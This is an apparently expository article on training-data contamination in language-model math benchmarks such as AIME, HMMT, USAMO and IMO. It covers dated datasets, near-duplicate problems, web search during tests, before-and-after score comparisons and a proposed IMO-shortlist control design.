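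The table describes the models as Alibaba released them, but *Seirênes* reports results after further training. The team took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 5.3% on the 2026 AIME, trained it with reinforcement learning, and reported 17.8% in May 2026. Qwen2.5's release date rules out contamination for the first score but not for the second, because the retrained model is newer than the exam.

The age and contents of the added training data matter for the second figure. The team drew its problems from two named public datasets, DAPO-Math-17K and OpenR1-Math. Anyone can download these and search them for the 2026 problems, so the claim is much easier to check than a company's statement about private data. The same reasoning applies to the smaller Qwen3 model's rise from 31.9% to 39.4% on the 2026 HMMT.

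The team also tracked accuracy on the 2025 and 2026 AIME during a longer training run. This would be a problem if the team had used those scores to decide when to stop training. The main results came from a 200-step schedule, nominally the same for all three models, which gave the team less opportunity to choose a stopping point that way.

*Seirênes* includes another test, IMO-Bench, which appeared on 3 November 2025, after all three models. That date shows only when its makers put the test together, and some of its olympiad-level problems may be older. *Seirênes* acknowledges this and treats the test as extra evidence, without claiming that every problem is new.

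### From a forum post to a training set

Problems posted on a forum often reach a model indirectly, and their dates can be lost in the process. Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one such route in full in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, because they built a training set from the Art of Problem Solving forum.

The team began with 1,076,712 forum discussion threads. A small language model checked the first post of each and discarded threads that did not ask a mathematical question, leaving 478,337. A larger model then extracted the question and any replies that contained a solution. Forum users write for other strong students and skip steps, so a third model rewrote every solution as a detailed step-by-step explanation. A program then removed questions that shared ten consecutive words with well-known tests,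 leaving about 652,000 pairs of questions and answers. The 647,255 pairs from before 2024 became a training set called AoPS-Instruct, and the team used later posts to build a test.

Two of these steps matter for anyone who relies on dates. Rewriting changes the wording of the forum solutions, so a search of the training set for the original text may find nothing. The filter can remove only the tests on its list, and a list drawn up in 2024 cannot include the 2025 AIME. A developer who reuses the program on newer threads therefore has to keep adding to the list.

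AoPS-Instruct was built from dated posts. Mahdavi and colleagues compared nine mathematics datasets, including NuminaMath, and only theirs had timestamps. Missing dates are a practical obstacle even for a scrupulous developer. A company that wants to train only on problems from before January 2025 can apply that rule to web pages it has crawled itself. With an undated collection of several hundred thousand problems, it can only check whether the whole collection predates the cutoff.

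Mahdavi and colleagues also checked how many forum questions had a match in NuminaMath, again by looking for shared runs of ten words. They found matches for 13.2% of questions posted between January and April 2023, but only 6.9% of those posted between May and August 2024, around the time NuminaMath came out. We would expect such a fall if newer questions had had less time to reach the collection. The forum and NuminaMath may have taken a problem from the same contest, so a match does not prove that NuminaMath copied the forum. Some of the late matches are probably old problems that users had reposted, so a thread can be newer than its problem. The method also misses reworded copies, so the true overlap may be higher.

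Problems from NuminaMath 1.5 then went into OpenR1-Math and DAPO-Math-17K, the two datasets behind the *Seirênes* training pool. A problem from February 2024 could therefore reach a Qwen model during training in 2026, long after Alibaba had released the model. For each problem in a batch, the *Seirênes* model makes eight attempts at the plain version and eight more for each misleading hint that the method adds.

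Researchers who fine-tune an open model can give two dates, one for the original model and one for the newest problem in their own data. If they don't know the second date, they can use the publication date of their newest dataset. Reporting only the original model's date makes contamination of the final model seem less likely than the evidence supports.

### Older problems that resemble new ones

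A model released before an exam cannot have been trained on the exam paper, but it may have been trained on near-duplicates that were already public. Balunovic and colleagues found similar problems online for eight problems from the 2025 AIME and one from the 2025 HMMT. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and two reports from the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos. Of the eight similar problems for the AIME, six are on Mathematics Stack Exchange, one is on the question-and-answer site Quora, and one is on the tutoring site Wyzant. Balunovic and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they write in their introduction that organisers' checks ensure that similar problems have not appeared before.

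The relative on Quora is the closest of the ones worked through here. The first problem of the 2025 AIME asks for the sum of all integer bases $b > 9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base $b$, these numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. The Quora question asks in what bases $b + 7$ divides $9b + 7$ without a remainder, so it has already done the translation. The rest takes two lines:

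$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$$

Since $b + 7$ divides the first term on the right, it must also divide 56. Because $b > 9$, $b + 7$ is greater than 16, and the only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56. So $b$ is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70. A model that had memorized a full reply to the Quora question would only have to discard the bases of 9 or less and add the other two.

For this pair, the appendix lists the address of the Quora page but not the date of the question. The question's wording is slightly odd, since a plain question about divisibility would not need to mention bases. Somebody may have asked it years ago about a similar exercise, or after the exam about this problem. An older model could have learned from it as a near-duplicate only in the first case. Anyone who compiles a list like this should record when each page appeared, just as they would for the exam.

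Other similar questions that were online before the exam reveal less. The second problem of the second 2025 AIME paper is to find the sum of the positive integers $n$ for which $n + 2$ divides $3(n + 3)(n^2 + 9)$. An older question on Stack Exchange has a quadratic expression in place of this cubic one, and different numbers. The same method solves both. Substituting the value of $n$ that makes the divisor zero into the expression gives a number that the divisor must also divide. For the AIME problem, $n = -2$ gives $3 \times 1 \times 13 = 39$, so $n + 2$ is 3, 13 or 39, and the values of $n$ add up to 49. The older question shows the method but not the answer, and many textbooks teach the same method, so it is debatable whether this overlap should count as contamination.

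Balunovic and colleagues concluded that these eight problems were mostly easier ones and did not affect the overall results. Their positions support the claim that they were easier, because AIME problems generally get harder through each paper of fifteen and none of the eight is among the last five. They are numbers 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10 in the first paper and 2, 7 and 10 in the second. A model that scores above 90% would almost certainly have solved most of them without having seen similar problems.

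The second part is less certain for weaker models, because the eight problems out of thirty that resemble ones on the web are worth almost 27 percentage points. But GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, averaged 11.7%, or about three and a half problems. Even if every problem it solved was among those eight, it failed more than half of them. So a similar problem on the web did not usually give this model an answer it could use. A newer model that has trained more heavily on competition problems may retain more.

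The HMMT had only one such problem, which resembles a puzzle about the longest path along the edges of a 3 × 3 grid. With only one exam of each kind, the difference between eight and one could be due to chance or to where the tool happened to look. A search also cannot show that no similar problems exist.

### Web search during the test

A model that can look up an exam paper does not need to have trained on it. Many AI systems can now search the web while they work on a question, and within a day or so after an exam a search may turn up the problems, the answers and several worked solutions. None of the four dates can rule out this kind of contamination. Qwen2.5 predates the 2026 AIME, but that is a safeguard only if the model is not connected to a search engine. For systems that can be connected to one, what matters is when the system was tested and whether it had internet access that day.

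Dekoninck and colleagues faced this problem when they moved from exams to questions based on recent research papers, which are public before the test begins. They wanted models to use mathematicians' tools, but unrestricted search could have led the models to the source papers. Since August 2026, they have run each model in an isolated environment on a local machine, with Python and the mathematics program SageMath but no internet connection. The same setup would work for a published exam.

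Isolation of this kind blocks connections from the evaluator's machine, but it would not block a search that a provider runs on its own servers before returning a reply. For a hosted model, the evaluator also has to switch off any search feature and trust that the setting works. A score reported without saying whether the model could search is hard to interpret, even when the model is older than the exam.

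Web search could help a little even while the exam is still secret. The tool that found most of the near-duplicates was an AI system with web access. A contestant or a model under test could use such a tool to find the same pages during the exam.

### Testing within days of the exam

Balunovic and colleagues accept that a developer could in theory update a hosted model with new problems before the evaluation. They reply that they run their evaluations from "a few hours to at most a few days" after a competition ends, and that training pipelines take much longer to absorb new data. Their argument therefore depends on how much time the developer had between the competition and the evaluation, rather than on the model's release date.

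The defence was reasonable in 2025 for models already available on the day of the exam, but it never covered models that MathArena added later. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast led the overall table of final-answer contests, and all three came out months after the February exams. The leaderboard marks such models, but a reader who remembers only that MathArena tests within days of an exam could easily apply the defence to their scores too.

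Developers now release models more often, but this has probably weakened the evidence from dates only slightly. Eight of the fourteen models in Zhao and colleagues' table date from April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 a month later. If a provider updates a hosted model once a month, on a random day, there is about a one-in-ten chance that an update falls within the three days after an exam. The chance that such an update contains the new problems is much smaller, because most of its training and testing would normally have taken place before the exam.

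Claude Opus 5 was released about two months after its cutoff. Even that short gap is far longer than a few days, so the defence holds for pretraining.

Dates are weaker evidence for the later stages of training because new problems can be prepared quickly. Dekoninck and colleagues turn a month of research papers into a set of checked questions with about $100 in model fees and one day of human review. They also applied their methods to older papers, produced almost 6,000 questions, and used these to improve a small model. An exam needs even less preparation because it is already a short list of problems with an answer key. A developer could probably add the AIME to an ongoing training run within days. It would still have to finish the run, test the model and deploy it, and no published evidence shows a major developer doing all of this within the window that MathArena used.

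MathArena now retires each monthly set of research questions after three months. By that standard, the February 2025 AIME would have stopped being a fresh test in May 2025, but researchers were still using it in the autumn of 2026.

Evaluators can strengthen the defence with little effort. They can download an open model's weights before the exam and publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file that would change if the file were altered. For a hosted model, they can record the exact version name and the time of every request. They can also give the model a fixed set of unrelated questions just before the exam and again during the test, since a sudden change in the answers would suggest that the provider had replaced the model. This check might miss a small update, and only the provider of a hosted model can confirm that nothing changed between the exam and the test.

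## Comparing scores on papers from before and after a model was trained

When dates cannot rule out that a model saw an exam in training, the model's scores can provide some evidence. A model that does much better on papers it could have seen than on equally hard papers it could not have seen probably owes part of its score to exposure. A before-and-after comparison measures this difference:

$$G = (s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}}) - d$$

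Here $s_{\text{old}}$ is the model's score on a paper published before its training cutoff, $s_{\text{new}}$ is its score on a later paper, and $d$ is the number of points by which the old paper is easier for a solver of the same ability. If a model scores 80% on the old paper and 60% on the new one, and the old paper is 5 points easier, then $G$ is 15 points. Running the model gives the two scores, but $d$ has to be estimated.

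The method came to mathematics from programming. In 2023, Roberts and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. They found that success rates rose with how often a problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub for problems older than the models' cutoff, but found no such link for later problems. Mahdavi and colleagues, who built the dated collection of forum questions described earlier, cite another precedent from programming, LiveCodeBench. It sorts coding problems by date so that evaluators can count only those dated after a model's cutoff.

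### Using human scores to correct for difficulty

Balunovic and colleagues estimate $d$ from the results of the thousands of students who sit the AIME each year. They match scores from the two years that fall at the same quantile of contestants, such as the 2024 and 2025 scores that beat 90% of them. If the contestants were equally strong in both years, matched scores reflect the same level of skill. Plotting each pair with the 2025 score on the horizontal axis and the 2024 score on the vertical, then joining the points, gives a line. A model with no special knowledge of the 2024 paper should land near this line.

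Let $F_{2025}(x)$ be the share of contestants who scored $x$ or less in 2025, and define $F_{2024}$ in the same way. A model's gap is then its vertical distance from the line:

$$G = s_{2024} - F_{2024}^{-1}\bigl(F_{2025}(s_{2025})\bigr)$$

Suppose a model scores 50% on the 2025 paper, which would put it ahead of 90% of contestants. If the contestant at that rank in 2024 scored 55%, we would expect the model to score about 55% on the 2024 paper. If the model scores 70%, that is 15 points higher than expected.

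Many models scored above the line on the 2024 AIME, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, or three to six of the thirty problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, was about 40 points above it, or twelve problems, which is more than the ten it averaged on the whole 2025 paper. Balunovic and colleagues call this "extreme contamination". The gaps were much smaller on the HMMT, probably because that contest is less prominent and developers are less likely to have trained on it. NuminaMath's AIME subset is consistent with this explanation.

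The researchers had also reported in February 2025 that reasoning models' results on older contests carried over well to new ones. Both findings can be true, since a model may solve four problems only because it was exposed to them and still be able to solve most of a new paper.

The 2024 and 2025 papers give a strict before-and-after comparison only for models trained between the two exams. QwQ-32B-Preview qualifies because it came out in November 2024. A model from the summer of 2025 may have seen both papers, in which case the gap between its scores would understate its exposure.

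The human line also depends on contestants being equally strong each year, which may not have been true in 2024. If the AMC leak of November 2023 let weaker students into the 2024 AIME, that year's quantiles would be too low, and uncontaminated models would appear above the line. The effect is probably small near the top of the distribution. The 2025 field may have had a similar problem.

Another assumption is that people and models find the same problems hard. Across the models and contests in Balunovic and colleagues' analysis, average accuracy was 68.6% in number theory and 48.8% in combinatorics. A paper with more combinatorics could therefore lower models' scores without being harder for students. But replacing three number theory problems out of thirty with combinatorics would lower the average model's score by only about 2 points, so the mix of topics is unlikely to explain gaps of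 10 to 20 points.

The line is least reliable at the top, where it is based on few students. Sixteen models scored above the figure for the top 1% of participants on the 2025 AIME. For these models, one or two problems can determine whether a result looks ordinary or suspicious.

### The luck of one paper

As noted earlier, Balunovic and colleagues treat a model's 120 answers to a thirty-problem paper as independent when they calculate a margin of error. For the original DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME, this gives 70.0%, plus or minus 8.2 points. A formula that allows for agreement between answers to the same problem gives a 95% margin of

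$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nk}\bigl(1+(k-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy, $n$ the number of problems, $k$ the number of answers to each, and $\rho$ the correlation between answers to the same problem. With $p = 0.7$, $n = 30$ and $k = 4$, the margins are as follows.

| Answers to the same problem | Margin for one paper | Margin for the difference between two such papers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ($\rho = 0$) | 8.2 points | 11.6 points |
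| Partly agree ($\rho = 0.5$) | 13.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Always agree ($\rho = 1$) | 16.4 points | 23.2 points |

If the four answers to each question always agree, the last three add no information, and the model has in effect answered 30 questions instead of 120. Evaluators can estimate how correlated the answers are from released data. A Stanford database lists individual responses from the MathArena tests of Balunovic and colleagues, covering 1,734 items and 104 test subjects.

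Balunovic and colleagues tested how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same paper. They took 100 answers per HMMT problem from each of four models and split them into 25 sets of four. The resulting scores were close together, but every set used the same thirty problems, so the experiment could not show how the models would have done on thirty different ones. A before-and-after comparison uses different problems, so it needs a wider margin of error.

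The widest margin is probably too pessimistic for the AIME. Organisers arrange each paper from easy to hard and aim for a similar standard every year, but the margin assumes that they draw problems at random from a large pool. Comparing against the human baseline also removes any difficulty that students and models share. Even so, a gap of 10 or 15 points for a single model could easily be luck. The margin for the difference between two thirty-problem papers never exceeds about 25 points at any scores, so a gap of 40 could not be luck.

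Testing more models does not solve this problem. Balunovic and colleagues have evaluated over 50, but all of them took the same papers. If the 2024 AIME happened to contain several problems that suit language models, all the models would benefit together. For $M$ models, the variance of the average gap is roughly

$$\sigma^2_{\text{papers}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M}$$

The first term is chance variation from the two papers, which all the models share, and the second is chance variation specific to each model. If each has a standard deviation of 6 points, one model's gap has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, and the average gap over fifty models still has one of 6.1. Adding models reduces only the second term, and reducing the first requires more papers.

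A shift shared by all the models doesn't change their order, so small contests can still be good for ranking them. Balunovic and colleagues find correlations above 80% between model rankings on the AIME, the HMMT and the CMIMC, a contest run at Carnegie Mellon University. They also compare pairs of models problem by problem, so an unusually hard problem counts against both. Results from different years can't be paired this way because each year's paper has different problems.

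The strongest evidence in the AIME results therefore comes from comparing models. QwQ-32B-Preview was 20 to 30 points further above the line than many other models tested on the same two papers, and a lucky pair of papers would have raised all their scores. The evidence that most models gained something from exposure is weaker, though the smaller gaps on the HMMT support that conclusion.

### Thousands of forum questions

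Using far more questions can make the comparison depend less on which questions a paper happens to contain. Mahdavi and colleagues tested 18 models on 5,216 questions that users posted on the Art of Problem Solving forum in 2023, and on 3,863 from January to August 2024. They kept only questions with a definite final answer and discarded those for which two language models extracted different answers. Graduate students checked a tenth of the 2024 questions, and 92% of their judgements marked the answer as correct.

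All 18 models did worse on the 2024 questions. Mahdavi and colleagues report declines of 2.4% to 23.6% over 18 months. These appear to be relative figures, because the models' yearly averages fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points, or 1.6 on average. The choice of questions alone gives each difference a margin of error of about 1 to 2 points, so fewer than half of the declines can be distinguished from chance. Testing 18 models adds little evidence of a real decline, because they all answered the same questions.

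Models may have had less exposure to the newer questions, since the share whose wording matched problems in NuminaMath fell from 12.6% to 8.7% across the whole year. For that change alone to lower the average score by 1.6 points, models would have had to score about 40 points higher on matching questions than on the rest. Strong memorisation could produce a gap that large, but many of the matches are probably common exercises that any model would find easier.

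No fixed group of students answers the forum questions each month, so they have no human baseline, and their difficulty seems to vary a good deal. Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 42.0% on the 2023 questions, 45.1% on those from March 2024 and 33.2% on those from August 2024. Exposure cannot easily explain why it did better on the March questions than on those from 2023. A large sample reduces the effect of chance but does not help estimate $d$.

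### Proof contests with different mixes of problems

Another approach is to combine several contests. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six proof competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models each wrote one proof per problem, and experts graded each proof from 0 to 7 points. All three scored higher on problems from before their cutoffs than on later ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap, 1.01 points, or 14.4% of the seven-point scale.

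ProofBench does not correct for difficulty, and the mix of contests differs before and after each cutoff. This matters most for the Putnam, where the models did best. All 36 Putnam problems are older than Gemini's cutoff, so they raise only its pre-cutoff average. For DeepSeek's revised R1, 12 of them came after the cutoff. The last column of the table gives the gaps without the Putnam, calculated from the published averages for each contest.

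| Model and stated cutoff | Average before cutoff | Average after cutoff | Gap | Gap without the Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, June 2024 | 3.02 (92 problems) | 2.59 (53 problems) | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, January 2025 | 2.73 (116 problems) | 1.72 (29 problems) | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, July 2024 | 1.95 (98 problems) | 1.55 (47 problems) | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Ma and colleagues attribute Gemini's large gap to its late cutoff. But R1, whose cutoff is six months earlier, has the same gap once the Putnam is left out.

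Results for individual contests vary even more. On the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), Gemini's average fell from 3.12 before its cutoff to 1.00 after it, while o3's rose from 3.71 to 5.17. Both "after" averages come from the same six problems in the 2025 contest, so if those problems had been unusually hard, o3 should have scored poorly too. The human line would not help here, because one model's score would look unusual whatever the value of $d$. Excluding both the EGMO and the Putnam reduces Gemini's gap to about 0.45 points.

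The IMO is the only contest of the six on which all three models did worse on problems from after their cutoffs (by 0.72 to 1.25 points). This is what one would expect if the models had seen the earlier problems in training, since the IMO is the most famous of these contests and its problems circulate widely. But the later averages come from only 6 or 12 problems. An evaluator could use the contestants' published marks to check whether students also found the later papers harder.

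If we assume a standard deviation of 2.5 points between problems, which is plausible when many proofs score close to 0 or 7, Gemini's overall gap has a 95% margin of error of about 1.0 point. The gap is therefore about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce. Differences in marking may also have contributed. Two experts marked every proof for the 2025 problems, but many proofs for older problems had only one marker. If the second marker caught errors that the first missed, the 2025 scores would be lower.

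Which problems count as "after" also depends heavily on the developers' stated cutoffs. Ma and colleagues treat 29 problems from 2025 as clean for all three models, but only the six IMO problems appeared after all three had been released. They recommend testing on competitions from the last three to six months and ask developers to disclose more about their training data.

### Famous contests and obscure ones

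An evaluator can also compare contests by fame instead of date, since problems from well-known contests are more likely to be in the training data. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models. Former IMO contestants and others who had come close to making their national teams judged each proof correct or incorrect. The paper compares the USAMO and the IMO shortlist with three lesser-known sources: the International Zhautykov Olympiad in Kazakhstan, the Swiss olympiad and seasonal contests in Bulgaria. Many of the lesser-known problems had to be translated into English first.

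The models did worse on the famous problems. The best model for each contest solved 18.0% of the IMO shortlist problems and 35.1% of the USAMO problems, compared with 63.5% of the Bulgarian problems and 87.5% of the Swiss ones, of which there were only eight. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters considerably more than contamination and that any effect of contamination is probably small.

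The first conclusion is well supported, but the second does not follow from this comparison. Even if exposure had added 10 points to the models' scores on the IMO shortlist, those scores would still have been far below the scores on the Swiss problems. To measure the effect of exposure, an evaluator needs contests of similar difficulty that differ in fame.

The USAMO and the Zhautykov olympiad are a closer match in difficulty, because the corpus describes the Zhautykov problems as near IMO level. The best model solved 34.2% of them, almost the same as the best score on the USAMO. The corpus also includes 33 IMO-level problems from a Romanian contest that were not publicly available, and the best model solved 43.3% of those. Neither comparison suggests a large benefit from exposure. However, with about 40 problems per contest, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 15 points or more,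 so a moderate benefit could easily go unnoticed.

### When models run out of room to improve

A before-and-after gap can appear only if a model loses marks on the new paper. No score can exceed 100%, so before any correction for difficulty the gap is at most $100 - s_{\text{new}}$ percentage points, where $s_{\text{new}}$ is the model's percentage score on the new paper. Dekoninck and colleagues report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. Even if it had memorised every earlier USAMO and scored 100% on each, the gap would be 2 percentage points, which is less than one of the 42 marks available.

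AIME scores have even less room to rise. The newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on MathArena's 2026 AIME test and GPT-5.4 at 99.17%, or one wrong answer in 120. IMO scores rose just as fast. On the 2025 paper, GPT-5 averaged 16 points out of 42 in Balunovic and colleagues' test, even though it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each problem. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 in a test by Cline, a company that makes a coding tool.

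If a model solves nearly every problem on papers from after its training, an equal score on older papers does not show that it has never seen them. Whether it has seen them also matters less, because it would probably have solved most of the older problems anyway.

Weak models have the opposite problem. In *Seirênes*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 10.2% on the 2024 AIME and 5.3% on the 2026 paper, a difference of only about one and a half problems, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Low scores also prevented a useful check on the 2024 AIME. Models released before that exam could have shown whether it was unusually easy for language models, but few of them could solve many AIME problems.

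### Where the comparison can still work

Many models score between these extremes, so a gap between their results on older and newer papers could still show. On MathArena's 2026 USAMO test, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 51.19%, according to The Aggregate Digest, another newsletter. The website Enterprise DNA gives 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator could compare these scores with the same models' results on earlier USAMO papers.

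Such a comparison would need several years of papers because each has only six problems. If a model earns full marks on half the problems in a single paper and nothing on the rest, its score has a margin of error of about 40 percentage points. The same judges should also mark all the papers. Human experts marked MathArena's 2025 USAMO answers, but a panel of three AI models marked the 2026 answers, so a change in scores between the two years could come from the marking.

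Harder final-answer problems are another option. MathArena's Apex 2025 set consists of especially difficult competition problems. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on Apex 2025 (Score %)*, a page that collects test results, listed scores from about 9% to 80% for individual models. GPT-5.4, which scored above 95% on the 2026 USAMO, scored 54.17%. These scores leave room for a gap between older and newer problems to show, but there is no obvious set to compare Apex 2025 with. No group of students has taken it as a single paper, and a matching 2026 set would need problems chosen in the same way. If evaluators chose the problems because earlier models had failed them, those models' scores on the set would be artificially low.

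Science olympiads may offer better pairs of papers, since they recur every year and have human results. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the best models matched or beat the top human scores in physics and biology, but not in chemistry, where they often got exact molecular structures wrong. Chemistry therefore leaves the most room for a difference between scores on the older and newer papers. The 2025 and 2026 international chemistry papers would be a natural pair for testing a model trained between those two summers.

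The published scores are not yet suitable for this comparison. For the 2026 contests, Zhao and colleagues gave the original images to models that could process them, but for the 2025 physics paper they reported results from a text-only version. A change in a model's score could therefore come from the change in question format.

An older model with frozen weights could replace the human line where no suitable human results exist. The original DeepSeek-R1 came out before both the 2025 and the 2026 AIME, so neither paper can have been in its training data. If R1 scored 5 points lower on the 2026 paper than on the 2025 one, the estimate of $d$ would be 5 points. If a model trained between the two exams scored 15 points lower, its gap would be the remaining 10 points. Because both models take the same two papers, some of the chance variation from the particular problems also cancels out.

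This would also work for MathArena's monthly questions from research papers, which no group of students has answered. The older model has to score well away from both 0% and 100%, and roughly the same problems have to be hard for both models. The EGMO results suggest that this second condition can fail even for models released within a few months of each other, so using several older models would be safer than using one.

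## Using shortlisted problems that stay secret for a year as a control group

A difference between a model's scores on exams from two different years could always reflect a difference in difficulty. The IMO's rules allow a comparison within a single year. The six exam problems are public after the exam, while about 25 others shortlisted by the same committee stay secret until the next IMO ends. If a model is trained during that year, its training data could include the six but should not include the others. If it does much better on the six than their difficulty would explain, a likely reason is that it was trained on them.

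This design follows from the rules, but no published study appears to have made the comparison. Researchers have tested models on shortlist problems, though mostly on ones that were already public. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) used public problems and acknowledged "a significant likelihood of data leakage", but concluded that leakage had not helped the models much. That conclusion was reasonable at the time. As Dekoninck and colleagues point out, no model in the study solved more than 5% of the problems, so the result is weak evidence about a model that solves half of them.

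### The estimator

The comparison needs two models. Model A is trained after the exam and released before the embargo on the unused problems ends. Model B is released before the exam. Let $e$ be the percentage of exam problems a model solves and $u$ the percentage of unused problems. The estimate of how much exposure helped model A is

$$\Delta = (e_A - u_A) - (e_B - u_B)$$

Suppose A solves five of the six exam problems (83%) and 13 of the 25 unused ones (52%), a gap of 31 points. B solves three of the six (50%) and ten of the 25 (40%), a gap of 10 points. Then $\Delta$ is 21 points.

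The second subtraction is needed because juries choose problems to give a range of difficulty and a mix of topics, rather than at random. According to Scholes's *42nd IMO 2001 shortlisted problems*, the 2001 jury chose A6, C2, C8, G2, G8 and N5. The letters stand for algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and higher numbers usually mean harder problems, so the jury took problems from near both ends of the scale. The 2025 paper also ranged widely in difficulty. The six Czech contestants together scored 41 of 42 possible points on problem 1 and 39 on problem 4, but 6 on problem 3 and none on problem 6.

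If the exam problems are easier on average than the unused ones, A and B will both do better on them, even if neither model has seen them. Subtracting B's gap from A's removes this advantage if it is the same size for both.

The gap between a model's scores on the two sets may not be the same size for both models if one is much stronger. Suppose an exam has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, and the unused set has five easy, ten medium and ten hard ones. If B solves only the easy problems, it scores 33% on the exam and 20% on the unused set, a gap of 13 points. If A solves the easy and medium ones, it scores 67% and 60%, a gap of 7. The estimate is then about −7 points, although neither model has memorised anything. Evaluators should therefore choose two models of similar ability, or use several older models and check that their gaps agree.

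### IMO 2025 as a worked case

The Czech olympiad organisation, Matematická olympiáda, published a report on the 2025 IMO by its team leader, Josef Tkadlec. The selection committee cut 235 proposals to a shortlist of 31, and the jury chose six, leaving 25 unused. The contestants sat the exam on 15 and 16 July 2025. The embargo on the unused problems ended with the 2026 IMO. The IMO's *News* (2026) page reported that year's closing ceremony on 20 July.

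| When the model was released | Six exam problems | 25 unused problems | Use in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 July 2025 | Not seen | Not seen | Model B |
| Between the exam and the end of the 2026 IMO | Possibly seen | Not seen, unless they leaked | Model A |
| After the 2026 IMO | Possibly seen | Possibly seen | None |

Evaluators can now run frozen open-weight models from the first two rows on all 31 problems without breaching confidentiality. Past shortlists came out quickly. Myers (2020), in *IMO 2019 shortlist*, noted that the 2019 problems were available the day after their embargo ended. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments*, posted many unused 2024 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, two days after the 2025 IMO. In August 2026, however, the IMO (2025) page for the 2025 problems still showed only the six from the exam. Evaluators still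 need to obtain the official booklet and should confirm that it contains 31 problems before starting.

Several models could serve as A. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in several languages, reports that Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and V4-Flash appeared three to eleven weeks after the first AIME paper of February 2026. All three came out more than six months after the 2025 IMO and well before the embargo ended. None of them has a published training cutoff, but the design does not need one. If a model's training data ended before July 2025, it had no exposure to the exam and $\Delta$ should be close to zero.

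Finding a suitable model B is harder. The revised DeepSeek-R1 of May 2025 is old enough, but it did poorly on the proof problems in Ma and colleagues' test, and other models of that time also solved few shortlist problems. A model that fails almost every problem has a gap near zero however much the problems differ in difficulty, so its gap can't be used to correct for that difference.

A better harness, the software that lets a model plan, check and retry its work, could raise an older model's scores. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) introduced such a harness. With it, the model GLM 5.2 scored 32.0 out of 42 points on the 2026 IMO, compared with 20.7 with its developer's own coding agent. The evaluator would have to test a model with the same harness on both the exam problems and the unused ones, and block web access.

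Very strong models cause the opposite problem. Tkadlec notes that some language models solved the first five problems of the 2025 exam perfectly. Exposure could raise such a model's score only on problem 6. Both extremes appeared on the 2026 exam. In the AutoFyn test, Claude Fable 5 completed the paper under both harnesses, while the weaker models failed problem 3 in all 18 of their runs.

The pairs should improve in later years. A frozen model from spring 2026 can be model A for the 2025 exam and model B for the 2026 exam. The unused problems from 2026 stay secret until the 2027 IMO in Hungary ends.

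### How large an effect the comparison could detect

Six exam problems are very few. If a model attempts each problem once and has probability $p$ of solving any of them, the standard error of its gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}(e-u) = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_e}+\frac{1}{n_u}\right)}$$

where $n_e$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of exam and unused problems. With $p$ = 0.5, $n_e$ = 6 and $n_u$ = 25, this is about 23 percentage points. The six exam problems account for most of it. Even with an unlimited supply of unused problems, the error would be about 20 points. Pooling five years gives 30 exam problems and 125 unused ones, which reduces the error to about 10 points.

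The final estimate subtracts one gap from another, which would increase the error if the two models' results were independent. But both models attempt the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones. An evaluator can use this by subtracting B's score from A's on each problem, then comparing the average difference on the exam problems with the average difference on the unused ones. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same problem and both gaps have the same standard error, then

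$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{2(1-r)}\;\mathrm{SE}(e-u)$$

| Correlation between the models | Standard error of $\Delta$, one year | Standard error of $\Delta$, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 points | 14 points |
| 0.5 | 23 points | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 14 points | 6 points |

An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. With a correlation of 0.8, one year's problems could detect an effect of about 40 points, the size of QwQ-32B-Preview's gap on the 2024 AIME. Five years' problems could detect an effect of about 18 points, larger than many of the other models' gaps on that exam.

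*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training language models, used 50 attempts per problem. Repeating problems removes only the chance variation between attempts at the same problem. If a model's chance of success varied evenly from 0 to 100% across problems, many repeats would reduce the standard error of its gap from 23 points to about 13.

Pooling problems from several years gives an average across generations of models rather than a measurement of any one model. A model released in spring 2026 may have seen the unused problems from 2024 and earlier, which were already public, so only the 2025 problems can serve as its control. Five years of data therefore require a new model A each year. Starting before 2025 would help little, because earlier models could hardly write olympiad proofs, and five years of data starting with 2025 would not be complete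 until the summer of 2030.

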